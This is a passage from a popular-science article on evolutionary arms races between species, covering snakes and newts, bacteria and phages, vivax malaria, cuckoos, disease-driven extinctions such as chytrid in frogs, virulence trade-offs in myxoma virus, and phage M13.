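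These drawbacks might reverse the race. Neither team measured survival or breeding, but slower garter snakes do survive less well in some populations. In California, the resistant channel goes from predominant to largely absent within about 150 kilometres, as one would expect if it helps snakes only near toxic newts and handicaps them elsewhere. *A Russian Doll of Resistance*, on lizards and snake venom, describes prey species that lost their resistance to venom after spreading beyond the range of venomous snakes.

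The escaped snakes are in a different position because toxic newts still surround them. A snake that lost its resistance would be in danger again, so selection can remove only the resistance it doesn't need. De-escalation might more plausibly start with the newts. Their toxin no longer protects them from these snakes, so if making it harms their survival or reproduction, they should evolve to make less, unless it still deters other predators. Resistance would then become useless to the snakes, and they could lose it too. Hanifin and colleagues looked for populations partway through such a decline, with snakes far ahead and both traits at intermediate levels, and found none. This is evidence against de-escalation so far, though the snakes may have escaped too recently for a decline to show.

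### Why bacteria outran their phages

In the early phage experiments with *Escherichia coli*, the bacteria escaped the phage much faster, within 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. Koskella and Brockhurst report similarly short arms races in cyanobacteria, the cholera bacterium and various marine bacteria.

The biologists Lenski and Levin proposed that bacteria have more ways to become resistant to phages than phages have to overcome that resistance. Many mutations alter or remove the surface molecule that a phage attaches to, and any of them may make the bacterium resistant. The phage then has to bind to the altered molecule or, if the molecule is gone, to a different one, and few phage mutations allow that.

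The argument is sound, but the asymmetry does not always stop a race. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* has the same advantage over phage Φ2, because one mutation can make the bacterium resistant to many phages, while the phage seems to need several mutations, acquired in steps, to infect many bacteria. Yet the two kept coevolving throughout a long experiment. Phages usually have larger populations and shorter generations than bacteria, which gives them more chances to acquire a rare mutation.

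Koskella and Brockhurst suspect that the early experiments ended quickly partly because of the strains used. The *E. coli* strain had long been kept in laboratories and has defects in a surface molecule that many phages attach to. Its phages had grown on it for so many cycles that they may have become too specialised to switch. The bacteria in the longer races had been isolated more recently, from a sugar beet leaf, an outbreak of diarrhoea and the ocean. This explanation fits the later *E. coli* experiment, in which a long race began once the phage had evolved to use a new surface protein.

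The asymmetry can also run the other way. Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, which stores fragments of phage DNA and uses them to recognise the phage when it returns. Recognition requires a specific match, so the phage can escape by changing the matching piece of its DNA.

### Barriers and restraints

*The evolution of barriers to exploitation* (Goodman and Ewald, 2021) distinguishes barriers from restraints. A *barrier* blocks exploitation completely, which halts the race. A *restraint* only reduces exploitation, so some parasites or predators still do better than others and the race continues. The gene variant behind sickle-cell anaemia is a restraint on the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*. People with one copy can still catch malaria, but they are less likely to die of it because the parasite reproduces less in their blood.

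Whether a defence is a barrier depends on the attacker as well as the defence. Smallpox vaccination was a barrier because the virus did not vary enough to produce a strain that escaped it. Influenza viruses do vary enough, so influenza vaccination is only a restraint. The defensive chemicals of pine trees keep out most plant-eating insects, but some pine beetles have evolved to tolerate these chemicals and use them to find vulnerable trees.

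A blocked attacker may die out or survive on another host. If it survives, a later mutation may let it through, which turns the barrier into a restraint and restarts the race. Barriers are also easy to overlook. A biologist who studies pines will see the beetles that get through and may forget the many insects that are missing because they can't.

The distinction between a barrier and a restraint is useful for describing what has happened but weak for predicting what will happen, because it depends on which mutations the attacker can produce, and biologists seldom know that in advance. A defence that has held for a thousand years may be a barrier, or it may be a restraint that the attacker can overcome only with a very rare mutation.

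### The Duffy mutation and vivax malaria

Goodman and Ewald's main example of a natural barrier is a human mutation that protects against *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite that causes about 14 million cases a year. The parasite enters young red blood cells by attaching to a protein on their surface, the Duffy receptor. More than 95% of people in West and Central Africa are "Duffy-negative", meaning that a mutation in the DNA that controls the receptor's gene keeps the protein off their red blood cells. Vivax malaria has long seemed nearly absent from the region. Goodman and Ewald suggest that the parasite was once common there and virtually disappeared as the mutation spread.

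Over the past two decades, however, doctors and researchers have reported more and more vivax infections in Duffy-negative people. Goodman and Ewald concluded that some strains had evolved a way around the missing receptor, restarting the arms race locally.

Later work casts doubt on that account. Sharp, Plenderleith and colleagues (2024), in *Origin of the human malaria parasite Plasmodium vivax*, review evidence that Duffy-negative people do make the receptor, but only briefly, on immature cells in tissues such as the bone marrow. *Unveiling P. vivax invasion pathways in Duffy-negative individuals* reports that vivax parasites can invade these cells, whatever the parasites' origin. If so, the parasite needed no new mutation, and many infections probably went unnoticed because they stayed in the marrow and left few parasites in the blood.

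Genetic comparisons have not revealed a special strain either. In Sudan and Ethiopia, where Duffy-positive and Duffy-negative people are both common, parasites from patients in the two groups did not differ noticeably at eight genetic markers. *Genomic analysis of Plasmodium vivax field isolates circulating in sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) compared 337 parasite genomes from around the world and found no clear evidence of selection on the African parasites' genes for invading cells. However, it had few usable sequences from Duffy-negative patients, so it could have missed a rare adaptation.

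The question is still open. *Blood group antigens and malaria susceptibility*, a 2025 review, takes the older view that some strains use other receptors and names two candidates. It also cites infection rates of 8.8% to 15% among Duffy-negative people. Those rates show that the protection is incomplete, but infection through the marrow could explain them equally as well as a new receptor.

The mutation still gives strong protection. *How Duffy Blood Group (FY) Polymorphism and Age Modulate Vivax Malaria Risk* (2025) reports that Duffy-negative residents of Mâncio Lima, in the Brazilian Amazon, had 4.0 vivax infections per 100 person-years, compared with 25 to 31 among residents with the receptor. By Goodman and Ewald's definitions, the mutation is therefore a strong restraint and may never have been a complete barrier. A restraint should keep the arms race going, but the parasite has shown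 no clear response. One possible reason is that most vivax parasites live outside Africa, among people who have the receptor, and would gain little from being able to infect people without it.

### Cuckoos and the rare-enemy effect

Weak selection of this kind can leave one side behind even when it could evolve a response. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the young cuckoo usually throws out or outcompetes the hosts' chicks, so the hosts often raise none of their own. Selection on hosts to resist cuckoos is still weaker than selection on cuckoos to fool hosts, because many hosts descend from birds that rarely or never met a cuckoo, while every living cuckoo descends from cuckoos that fooled their hosts. This is the rare-enemy principle, which cuckoo biologists call the rare-enemy effect.

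A simple calculation shows how rarity can make a defence useless. Suppose a fraction p of nests receives a cuckoo egg, and a bird that recognises and removes it saves B of its own young. In the other nests, the bird mistakenly removes one of its own eggs with probability e and so loses C young. Recognition pays only if

pB > (1 − p)eC

The illustrative values here are B = 4, e = 0.1 and C = 1. If cuckoos visit 10% of nests, recognition saves an average of 0.4 young per nest and loses 0.09, so it spreads. If they visit 2%, it saves 0.08 and loses 0.098. Hosts then do better to accept every egg, even though each cuckoo visit still destroys a whole brood. Cuckoos have no such threshold, because a cuckoo whose eggs are always rejected has no offspring.

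Field evidence broadly supports this. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts*, placed foreign eggs with several host species and found that those under heavier parasitism were quicker and more likely to reject eggs unlike their own. Host populations with no history of parasitism have little or no ability to recognise foreign eggs, according to *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos*. But *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes in a cuckoo host breeding in the absence of brood parasitism* describes a host that kept rejecting foreign eggs where there were no cuckoos, so keeping the defence may reduce the host's fitness only slightly.

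The same reasoning helps explain why hosts that are so good at spotting a cuckoo's egg will feed the enormous chick that hatches from it, a puzzle that interested Dawkins and Krebs. *Ejecting chick cheats* calls the explanation the "rarer enemy" effect. If cuckoos visit 10% of nests and the hosts remove nine in ten cuckoo eggs, only about 1% of nests ever contain a cuckoo chick. With the values above, recognising the chick would save 0.04 young per nest and lose 0.099. The real saving would usually be smaller, because the cuckoo chick may already have thrown out the hosts' brood by the time they recognise it. A good defence against eggs therefore removes most of the selection for a defence against chicks.

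That also means the hosts need not stay behind for good. If cuckoos evolve eggs that the hosts can't tell from their own, more cuckoo chicks hatch, and the hosts begin to benefit from recognising them. Gerygones, small songbirds of Australia and nearby islands, fit this prediction because they accept the cuckoo's eggs but throw out its chicks.

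## Extinction of one side or both

A host that cannot keep up with its enemy may go extinct, and so may an enemy that has no other host. But an enemy seldom drives its only host extinct, because its own population usually collapses first.

### Why rarity protects the victim

Cheetahs that ate only impalas would have trouble catching the last one. As impalas became scarce, cheetahs would spend longer searching between kills, and most would starve or fail to breed while some impalas were still alive. Parasites have a similar problem. An infected animal has to pass the parasite on before it dies or recovers, and in a sparse population it may not meet another host in time.

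Epidemiologists describe this with the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of others that one infected animal infects when the rest of the population is susceptible. An infection spreads if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. *The shape of the contact–density function matters when modelling parasite transmission* gives the simplest form as

R₀ = βN

where N is the number of hosts in an area and β measures how easily the infection passes between them. Suppose β is 0.002. With 1,000 hosts, each infected animal infects two others and the disease spreads. The threshold is 500 hosts, where R₀ equals 1. If the disease reduces the population to 300, R₀ falls to 0.6. Ten infected animals then infect six others, those six infect fewer than four, and the outbreak ends after about 15 new infections. Even if every infected animal dies, about 275 hosts outlive the parasite.

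In *Experimental evidence of a pathogen invasion threshold*, Dallas, Krkošek and Drake (2018) looked for a host density below which a pathogen can't spread, using water fleas and a fungus that kills them. They set up 90 small populations at six densities, from 20 to 640 fleas per litre, and added about 500 spores to each. The fungus failed to spread at the two lowest densities, and infections rose suddenly between 80 and 160 fleas per litre. The lowest densities meant only one or two fleas per tube, so luck must have played some part. The experiment mainly tested whether a fungus can invade a sparse population, while extinction depends on what happens as a parasite thins out a dense one. In a few tubes that came closer to that case, the fungus infected some fleas but then failed to spread because the flea population had crashed.

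The record in the wild, at least up to 2006, agrees with the theory. According to *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 paper on a disease of Tasmanian devils, no parasite restricted to one host species was known to have driven that species entirely extinct.

### What removes the protection

Parasites have nevertheless helped drive many species extinct. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) reviews the conditions that make this possible.

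The most important is a *reservoir*, a second host that tolerates the parasite and keeps producing it while the vulnerable host declines. Some parasites don't need a second host because they survive in the environment. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome in hibernating bats persists in their caves, so a bat can catch it even when few other bats are left.

Transmission also may not fall as the population becomes sparser. Animals usually seek out mates however rare they are, so an animal with a sexually transmitted infection may infect two others whether the population is 1,000 or 20. R₀ then stays at 2 and there is no threshold. Tasmanian devils have an infectious cancer whose cells spread through bites, and they bite each other particularly when mating. The worry is that the cancer will keep spreading even as devils become rare. Devil populations have evolved rapidly at genes linked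 to resistance, but McCallum and colleagues still describe the cancer as a threat to the species.

A small population can die out through bad luck. If each animal independently has an 80% chance of dying from a disease, the chance that all of them die is 33% in a group of five and about two in ten billion in a group of 100. The last known snails of the Polynesian species *Partula turgida* died of an infection in a colony at London Zoo. This is one of very few extinctions that biologists can firmly attribute to a disease, although other causes had already eliminated the species in the wild.

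Finally, a new enemy can do great damage because its victims have had no time to evolve resistance. The white-nose fungus seems to have coexisted with European bats for millennia. In North America, where biologists first detected it in 2006, it has wiped out several bat species locally or regionally. Hawaii's land birds faced several of these conditions together, since they lived on islands and malaria was new to them and spread through mosquitoes. At least 12 species disappeared around the start of the twentieth century, and several of the survivors live only at altitudes too cold for the parasite to spread.

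Queller and Strassmann describe how Guam's birds lost their defences against predators like the brown tree snake while the island had none, presumably because the defences reduced the birds' fitness, and how the snake wiped the birds out after people introduced it. The snake also eats lizards and rodents, so it did not starve as the birds disappeared. Nobody has measured how much the defences had reduced the birds' fitness, but where defences have this effect, any species that has outlived its enemies would tend to lose them and become more vulnerable to the next enemy.

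### Frogs and the chytrid fungus

The worst known case is chytrid (*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*), a fungus that infects the skin of amphibians. It came from Asia, and the amphibian trade spread it around the world during the past century. Its spores swim, so a frog can catch it from the water without meeting another frog. Tadpoles carry it in their mouthparts, and more tolerant species often live in the same streams. Spores can therefore remain plentiful while a susceptible species dies out.

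Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, estimated that chytrid diseases had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5% of known amphibian species. Of these, 90 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. In September 2026, Baisas repeated the figure of at least 90 extinctions in *Frogs wear bacterial suits of armor to fight off deadly fungus*.

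A stricter count is much lower. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues, 2023) reports only 37 documented amphibian extinctions from all causes over about 150 years. It lists another 185 species as possibly extinct, because the international Red List of threatened species has strict requirements for declaring extinction. Disease was the main cause for 79% of the species that became possibly extinct between 1980 and 2004, and for 89% of those added since. Some of the missing species may still be alive. *Simultaneous Detection of Missing Amphibians and Their Fungal Pathogen* reports DNA traces of a Brazilian frog that nobody had found for more than 40 years.

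Scheele and colleagues found early signs of recovery, mostly small increases in individual populations, in 60 of the 292 surviving species whose population trends they knew. A typical species that had lost more than 90% of its numbers had less than a one in ten chance of recovering. Luedtke and colleagues counted 57 amphibian species whose status has improved since 1980 without human help, most of them after declines linked to chytrid.

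Chytrid fungus wiped out most populations of the Sierra Nevada yellow-legged frog, but a few survived and recovered, and their frogs are more resistant to infection. Over 15 years, researchers moved frogs from these populations to sites that had lost theirs. *Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery* reports that the frogs could establish new populations even though the fungus was still present.

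Other species have not responded so well. Earlier exposure to chytrid does not protect harlequin toads (Panama Amphibian Rescue and Conservation Project, *Prior exposure to chytrid fungus does not protect harlequin toads*, 2026). In Tanzania, chytrid had driven the Kihansi spray toad extinct in the wild by 2009. Conservationists released 1,000 captive-bred toads in February 2022, and 98% of them died. *Monitoring the Prevalence and Distribution of Chytrid Fungus* found the fungus in 32% of samples from amphibians in the toad's home gorge, though the deaths may have had other causes.

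Many of these species probably died out before an arms race could begin, since the fungus was deadly when it arrived and they had no time to evolve a response. Their extinctions are therefore better evidence of what a new enemy can do than of how long-running arms races end. The yellow-legged frogs have at least evolved in response to the fungus, but it is unclear whether the fungus will evolve in turn.

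### Bacteria that eliminate their phages

In the laboratory, researchers can watch an arms race from its first day until one side dies out. Some of the clearest cases involve CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that stores fragments of phage DNA called *spacers*.

Phages die out when too few of their encounters with bacteria lead to a successful infection. Each successful infection bursts the host and releases B new phages. In *Dynamics of immune memory and learning in bacterial communities*, Bonsma-Fisher, Goyal and Bitbol (2023) calculate that, to a first approximation, at least one in B encounters must succeed for the phages to survive. With 100 phages per burst, they decline once bacteria destroy more than 99% of the phages that enter them. If the bacteria are growing quickly, a larger share of encounters must succeed.

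The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can push its phages below the threshold within days. *CRISPR-Cas in Pseudomonas aeruginosa provides transient population-level immunity against high phage exposures* (Watson, Capria and colleagues, 2024) describes populations infected with either a thousand or ten million phages. At both doses, the phages multiplied to more than a billion per millilitre and then died out by the sixth day. In a longer experiment at the higher dose, the average population had acquired about 16,000 different sets of spacers by day 2. Together these covered all 5,377 sites on the phage's genome that the immune system can target. A mutant phage that escapes one bacterium's spacers will therefore probably run into different spacers in the next. The bacteria need far less variety than this. In earlier work by the same group, 24 spacers consistently drove the phage extinct when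 every bacterium was immune.

*Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium used to make yoghurt, takes longer to eliminate its phage, and the two coevolve in the meantime. In *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race*, Common, Morley and colleagues (2019) infected each of 48 populations with one of four doses, from a million to a billion phages, and moved 1% of each culture into fresh broth every day for up to 30 days. At the highest dose, both bacteria and phages quickly died out in 11 of 12 populations, probably because the phages killed the bacteria before immunity could spread and then had nothing left to infect. By day 16, the phage had disappeared from 44 of the 48 populations, including those 11. It lasted all 30 days in two populations.

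Common and colleagues then ran a time-shift experiment on eight populations in which both sides had survived for at least nine days. The table gives the average share of bacteria that the phages could infect.

| | Phages from day 1 | Phages from day 4 | Phages from day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bacteria from day 1** | 98% | 90% | 85% |
| **Bacteria from day 4** | 17% | 74% | 79% |
| **Bacteria from day 9** | 0% | 1% | 36% |

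Both the phages and the bacteria escalated. Phages from day 9 could infect 79% of the bacteria from day 4, compared with only 17% for phages from day 1. But the bacteria improved faster, and the share of bacteria from the same day that phages could infect fell from 98% to 36%.

Common and colleagues think the bacteria gained the advantage because a new spacer burdens them very little, while a phage needs a suitable mutation for every spacer that targets it. If one phage in a million carries a mutation that evades a particular spacer, only about one in a trillion will evade two at once. The rarity of these mutations limits the phage, so the explanation holds even if the mutations do it no harm.

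These extinctions happened in simple cultures with one strain of bacterium and one phage. In other experiments with *S. thermophilus*, phages tended to last longer when the culture contained several kinds. Few wild bacteria acquire spacers often enough for researchers to observe it. Westra and Levin (2020) argue in *It is unclear how important CRISPR-Cas systems are for protecting natural populations* that nobody knows how often CRISPR protects bacteria outside the laboratory.

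### How the protection fades

An enemy that has been eliminated may still survive if it returns. In the 30-day experiment on *P. aeruginosa*, Watson and colleagues added fresh phages on day 5, and these died out in all six populations. The phages they added on day 10 survived for the rest of the experiment.

The bacteria still had about 9,000 to 11,000 different sets of spacers, so lack of variety was not the problem. But only about a quarter of the bacteria were now immune through CRISPR. Mutants that had changed or lost their pili, which this phage attaches to, had largely replaced those with CRISPR immunity. These mutants are safe from the phage but do not protect their neighbours, because a phage that cannot attach to them remains in the broth and may infect a susceptible bacterium. By contrast, a bacterium with CRISPR immunity takes the phage in and destroys it.

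The mutants probably spread because they do better when phages are abundant. CRISPR acts only after a phage has entered the cell, so every attack does an immune bacterium some harm. The timing of their spread is less certain, because in a shorter experiment, populations given the same high first dose still eliminated phages added on day 10, while those given a low first dose did not.

### Evolutionary suicide

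In these cultures, selection among individual bacteria left the whole population less protected. Selection can in principle even drive a population extinct, which biologists call *evolutionary suicide*.

The model of the cheetah and the impala shows how this could happen. With equal stakes, both species evolve towards a speed of 2.5, where each one's fitness is only 0.19. Suppose cheetahs need a fitness of at least 0.25 to replace the animals that die, while impalas need only 0.15. Once both species pass a speed of about 2.24, the cheetah population starts to shrink. But an extra unit of speed still adds 0.25 to a cheetah's fitness and subtracts only about 0.22, so faster cheetahs still leave more offspring than slower ones. The cheetahs keep getting faster until they die out, and the impalas survive.

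A real population would often survive, because as cheetahs became rarer, each would have more impalas to itself and its fitness would rise again. Evolutionary suicide therefore usually requires something that cancels this gain, such as difficulty finding a mate when few animals are left. A population can then pass a tipping point and collapse, even though each evolutionary change that led there benefited the individuals that had it. Predators can also drive themselves extinct by overhunting if those that kill the most prey leave the most offspring, though migration between local populations can limit this.

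Most of the support for evolutionary suicide comes from mathematical models. To demonstrate it in the wild, biologists would have to show that selection had favoured the fatal trait and rule out other causes such as drought or disease. The 11 *S. thermophilus* cultures that lost both bacteria and phages are not examples, since the high starting dose explains the result without any evolution.

### The races that are missing

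According to Queller and Strassmann, it is not known how much conflict between species adds to extinction. They doubt that it is the main cause of mass extinctions but think it might contribute a good deal to the steady background rate, which Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis was originally meant to explain.

Records of past extinctions do not reliably show how often disease was the cause. McCallum and colleagues cite a survey that attributed only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions to infectious disease, but they expect the true number to be higher because the evidence is often lost with the species. On Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, two native rat species apparently died out within a decade of the arrival of black rats in 1899. Among museum specimens of the native rats, only those collected after 1899 contain DNA from a parasite common in black rats. This strongly suggests that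 the parasite killed them off, but researchers cannot confirm it by experiment because no native rats are left to infect.

The cause of even a recent loss can take decades to establish. Frogs died off at a research station in Brazil's Atlantic Forest between 1979 and 1982, and some scientists blamed the climate. Penn State's *Ecological cold case* (2026) reports that museum specimens now point to chytrid fungus, which scientists did not formally describe until 1999.

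Unrecorded extinctions also distort the evidence on how arms races end. Biologists can study garter snakes and newts, or water fleas and their parasites, because both sides are still alive or left dormant stages. Pairs in which one side died out early have mostly left no trace. The *S. thermophilus* experiment suggests how large this bias could be. By day 30, 46 of the 48 cultures had lost the phage. A biologist who saw the cultures only on that day would have found bacteria and phage living together in the other two, and could have concluded that such pairs normally coexist.

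Natural populations have refuges and newcomers that a flask lacks, so the proportion may differ in the wild. But the share of surviving pairs in a stalemate or a cycle is weak evidence of how likely a new race is to end that way.

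## Milder parasites and the path to mutualism

Selection favours the parasites that spread best, and although a parasite needs living hosts, these are often not the mildest. Some parasites do become milder, and a few become useful to their hosts, but textbooks have gone further and presented harmless coexistence as the natural end of the contest between parasites and hosts.

### How much harm pays

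The simplest formula for R₀, the average number of others that one infected host infects, leaves out how long an infection lasts. A fuller version includes it:

R₀ = bN / (m + a + g)

Here b is the rate of transmission, N the density of hosts, m the rate at which hosts die of other causes, a the extra rate at which the infection kills them, and g the rate at which they recover. An infection ends when the host dies or recovers, so if the rates are per day, it lasts 1/(m + a + g) days on average. When a is higher, the parasite kills its hosts sooner and has less time to reach new ones.

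If that were the only effect of a, the best value for the parasite would be zero. But Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, credit the theorists May and Anderson with showing that harmless coexistence is the expected end only if virulence affects neither transmission nor the length of an infection. Often it affects both. A parasite has to multiply to spread, and multiplying uses up the host's resources and damages its tissues.

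Suppose that b rises with the square root of a, so that a parasite that kills four times as fast also spreads twice as fast. With b = c√a, where c is a constant, the formula becomes

R₀ = cN√a / (m + a + g)

A small increase in a raises the top of this fraction in the proportion 1/(2a) and the bottom in the proportion 1/(m + a + g). R₀ peaks where the two are equal, which means 2a = m + a + g, or

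a = m + g

The best virulence is therefore an intermediate one, equal to the rate at which infections would end anyway, because a parasite loses little by killing a host that will soon recover or die of something else. The table shows three strains with m = 0.01, g = 0.03 and cN = 1.

| Death rate from infection (a) | New infections per day (bN) | Average length of infection | R₀ | Infected hosts killed by the infection |
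|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 20 days | 2.0 | 20% |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 12.5 days | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 5 days | 2.0 | 80% |

If infection with any of these strains makes a host immune to all of them, the middle strain displaces the other two, because it can keep spreading until only 40% of hosts are susceptible, while the others need at least 50%.

*Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* (Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild, 2023) uses a more general curve than the square root, with b rising in proportion to aⁿ, where n lies between 0 and 1. The best a is then (m + g) × n/(1 − n), at which the infection kills a fraction n of the hosts it infects. If n is 0.8, a parasite perfectly adapted to its host kills 80% of those it infects. The calculation assumes that hosts mix freely, and the best virulence can differ where infections pass mainly between neighbours.

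The formula also predicts that parasites can evolve to be deadlier when hosts evolve to recover faster. If the recovery rate g rises from 0.03 to 0.07, the best virulence a for the parasite doubles from 0.04 to 0.08. A parasite that has become milder may therefore become deadlier again as its hosts' defences improve.

### Myxoma virus in Australian rabbits

The best-known test of this theory began as pest control. European settlers had brought rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century, and the animals were ruining crops and pasture. In 1950, researchers infected wild rabbits at five sites in the Murray Valley with myxoma virus. The virus causes only a harmless skin tumour in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit. It seemed to die out in Australia, but in December it reappeared and spread across much of the south-east. Within a few months it had killed tens of millions of rabbits,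 perhaps hundreds of millions.

The original strain of myxoma virus killed about 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. Over the following decades, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected viruses from the field and tested them on laboratory rabbits, which belong to the same species but had never evolved with the virus. Any change in the death rate therefore came from the virus. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* (Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues, 2012) reports that slightly milder strains dominated within two years, even though people kept releasing highly virulent ones. Those milder strains still killed 90% to 99% of laboratory rabbits. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) reports that most strains killed 60% to 95% between 1951 and 1980.

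The original strain lost out to milder ones because of how the virus spreads. Mosquitoes pick it up on their mouthparts as they probe an infected rabbit's skin, and it does not multiply inside them. Transmission therefore depends on how much virus is in the skin and how long the rabbit survives. The original strain killed rabbits in 10 to 12 days, while the typical strains of later decades took 17 to 28. Very mild strains also spread poorly, because the rabbit's immune system soon controlled them and left little virus for mosquitoes to pick up.

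In 1952 a French landowner infected two wild rabbits with a different strain. It spread across Europe, and milder viruses and resistant rabbits again evolved there. The 2012 study by Kerr and colleagues compared 24 virus genomes and reconstructed 482 mutations, only two of which had occurred independently on both continents. No mutation was found only in viruses of one level of virulence. The outcomes were therefore similar because selection was similar, not because the virus had only one genetic way to become milder.

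The square-root curve predicts that the virus will kill half the rabbits it infects, but most strains killed more. A steeper curve would fit better, but the result also depends on which rabbits are infected. In transmission experiments on laboratory rabbits, strains that killed 50% to 70% spread best, yet somewhat deadlier strains were more common in the wild. By then, wild rabbits were becoming resistant, which meant they still caught the virus but controlled it better. A strain that kills most laboratory rabbits may be close to the best strength for spreading among resistant ones.

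Many viruses from the 1990s caused a different disease in laboratory rabbits, with few of the usual skin swellings but a collapse of the immune system. The rabbits lost white blood cells, and bacteria multiplied throughout their bodies without provoking inflammation. Some of these viruses killed faster than the 1950 strain. Kerr and his coworkers interpreted the new disease as the virus's response to resistant rabbits, as in an arms race.

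In the 2022 study, Kerr and colleagues tested five viruses from 2012 on fully susceptible rabbits. Three killed every animal within 9 to 13 days, a fourth was nearly as lethal, and the fifth was much weaker. But these results are hard to compare with Fenner's, because bacteria now cause many of the deaths. In an earlier experiment with a virus from 1993, treating rabbits with antibiotics lengthened their average survival from 11.7 to 16.1 days.

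Kerr and colleagues suggest that selection favoured viruses that prevent inflammation in the skin, because they can multiply there for longer and reach more mosquitoes. In some strains, preventing inflammation would also leave the rabbit defenceless against bacteria. If they are right, the high death rate is a side effect of better transmission. Either way, the fall in virulence was only one phase of the contest. What followed fits the formula's prediction that better host defences select for deadlier parasites, although the formula also allows other outcomes.

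### Did resistance rise in an arms race?

In *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023) dispute the arms-race account. They collected 37 trials from 1950 to 1995 in which researchers had infected wild-caught Australian rabbits with known strains of the virus. Death rates depend on the virus as well as the rabbits, so they measured a group's resistance by the strength of the virus that would kill half of it. They expressed that strength in standard deviations above a virus that kills half of rabbits with no evolved resistance. In 1961, for example, the original strain, rated 3.4, killed 71% of rabbits from Ouyen in Victoria. A virus rated 2.85 would have killed half of them, so their resistance was 2.85.

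The rabbits' resistance to the virus rose by about 2.4 standard deviations in the first ten years, stayed almost level for 10 to 15 years, and then rose sharply again. The second rise followed the arrival of European rabbit fleas. Australians began introducing the fleas in 1968 as extra carriers of the virus, and they were widespread by 1975. Fleas spread the virus among young rabbits in winter, when the cold makes the disease deadlier. Rabbits from a site too dry for fleas still had low resistance in the late 1980s.

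The long pause is harder to explain. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, three-quarters of young rabbits caught the virus each year between 1968 and 1971, and 60% recovered, so selection for resistance should have continued. Cooke and colleagues suspect that food shortage weakened it. In the early years, the few survivors had plenty to eat and bred well. By the late 1960s there were many more rabbits, and a fifth of the older young at Lake Urana caught the disease, recovered and then died soon afterwards, apparently of hunger, so they were unlikely to pass on any resistance they had.

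In Britain, where fleas were already present when the virus arrived in 1953, resistance rose more slowly, at about 0.14 standard deviations per generation compared with 0.21 to 0.26 during Australia's first decade. If fleas make the disease deadlier, they can also slow the rise of resistance. When almost every infected rabbit dies, most of the next generation comes from rabbits that avoided infection, and these need not be resistant.

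Cooke and colleagues conclude that this history fits neither the Red Queen nor a strict arms race, in which resistance should rise steadily as the virus becomes more virulent. They have good evidence that a third species and the food supply strongly affected the pace of change. However, an arms race can pause and then resume. The trials also measured changes only in the rabbits, and they ended in 1995, too early to show whether the viruses that cause immune collapse have selected for still more resistance.

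Researchers also had to use stronger viruses as rabbits became more resistant, so the effects of a trial's date and its virus strain are hard to separate. Cooke and colleagues checked their results against records of rabbit numbers, which fell when the virus arrived, recovered as resistance rose, fell again after the fleas came and then recovered again. These records support the two-step pattern but cannot show how much of each step was a response to changes in the virus.

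### Parasites that pass from parent to offspring

Myxoma virus spreads by *horizontal transmission*, meaning it passes between rabbits whether or not they are related. If it infects three other rabbits before killing its host, it can keep spreading even though that host never breeds again. Under *vertical transmission*, a parasite passes from parent to offspring, so its success depends on how well its host reproduces.

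The trade-off formula can include this. Suppose that infected hosts give birth at rate B and that a fraction v of their young inherit the infection. With the square-root curve, the model of Shillcock and colleagues then gives a best virulence of

a = m + g − vB

Each time an infected host gives birth, the parasite now has a chance to spread, and killing the host ends those chances. If m + g is 0.04 as before, B is 0.02 and half of the young inherit the infection, the value of a that is best for the parasite falls from 0.04 to 0.03.

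A parasite that spreads only from parent to offspring has to meet a stricter condition. If an infected host leaves F offspring for every one that an uninfected host leaves, and a fraction t of them inherit the infection, the infection becomes more common only when F × t is greater than 1. If it reduces the number of offspring by 10% and all of them inherit it, an infection that starts in half the population will be in only about 26% of it after ten generations. To persist, the parasite must benefit the host, spread horizontally as well, or interfere with the reproduction of uninfected hosts. Even a helpful infection can slowly disappear if some offspring don't inherit it, as when F is 1.1 and t is 0.9, which makes F × t 0.99.

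### Experiments with phage M13

With phages, researchers can change how a parasite spreads and observe the effects. In early experiments, the biologist Jim Bull and his team created conditions that favoured vertical transmission, and the viruses became much milder within a few dozen generations, according to National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends*.

In *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016) ran a larger experiment with a phage that does not kill its host. An infected bacterium releases thousands of new phages, and its daughter cells usually inherit the infection. To their surprise, the phage was helpful from the start. Infected bacteria grew faster and reached higher densities than uninfected ones in the experiment's small wells.

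The researchers moved the cultures to fresh wells once a day for 20 days and varied how many uninfected bacteria of the original strain they added each time. Adding more gave the phage more opportunity to spread horizontally. Each treatment had 18 populations, and another 18 evolved without the phage.

| Newcomers among the bacteria at each transfer | How the phage could spread | Result after 20 transfers |
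|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly to daughter cells | No phage recovered from 15 of 18 populations |
| About 1% | To daughter cells and newcomers | Infected bacteria grew clearly faster than the infected ancestor |
| About 50% | To daughter cells and newcomers | No clear gain in growth rate over the infected ancestor |
| 100% | To newcomers at every transfer | Phages no more harmful to the original bacteria than before |

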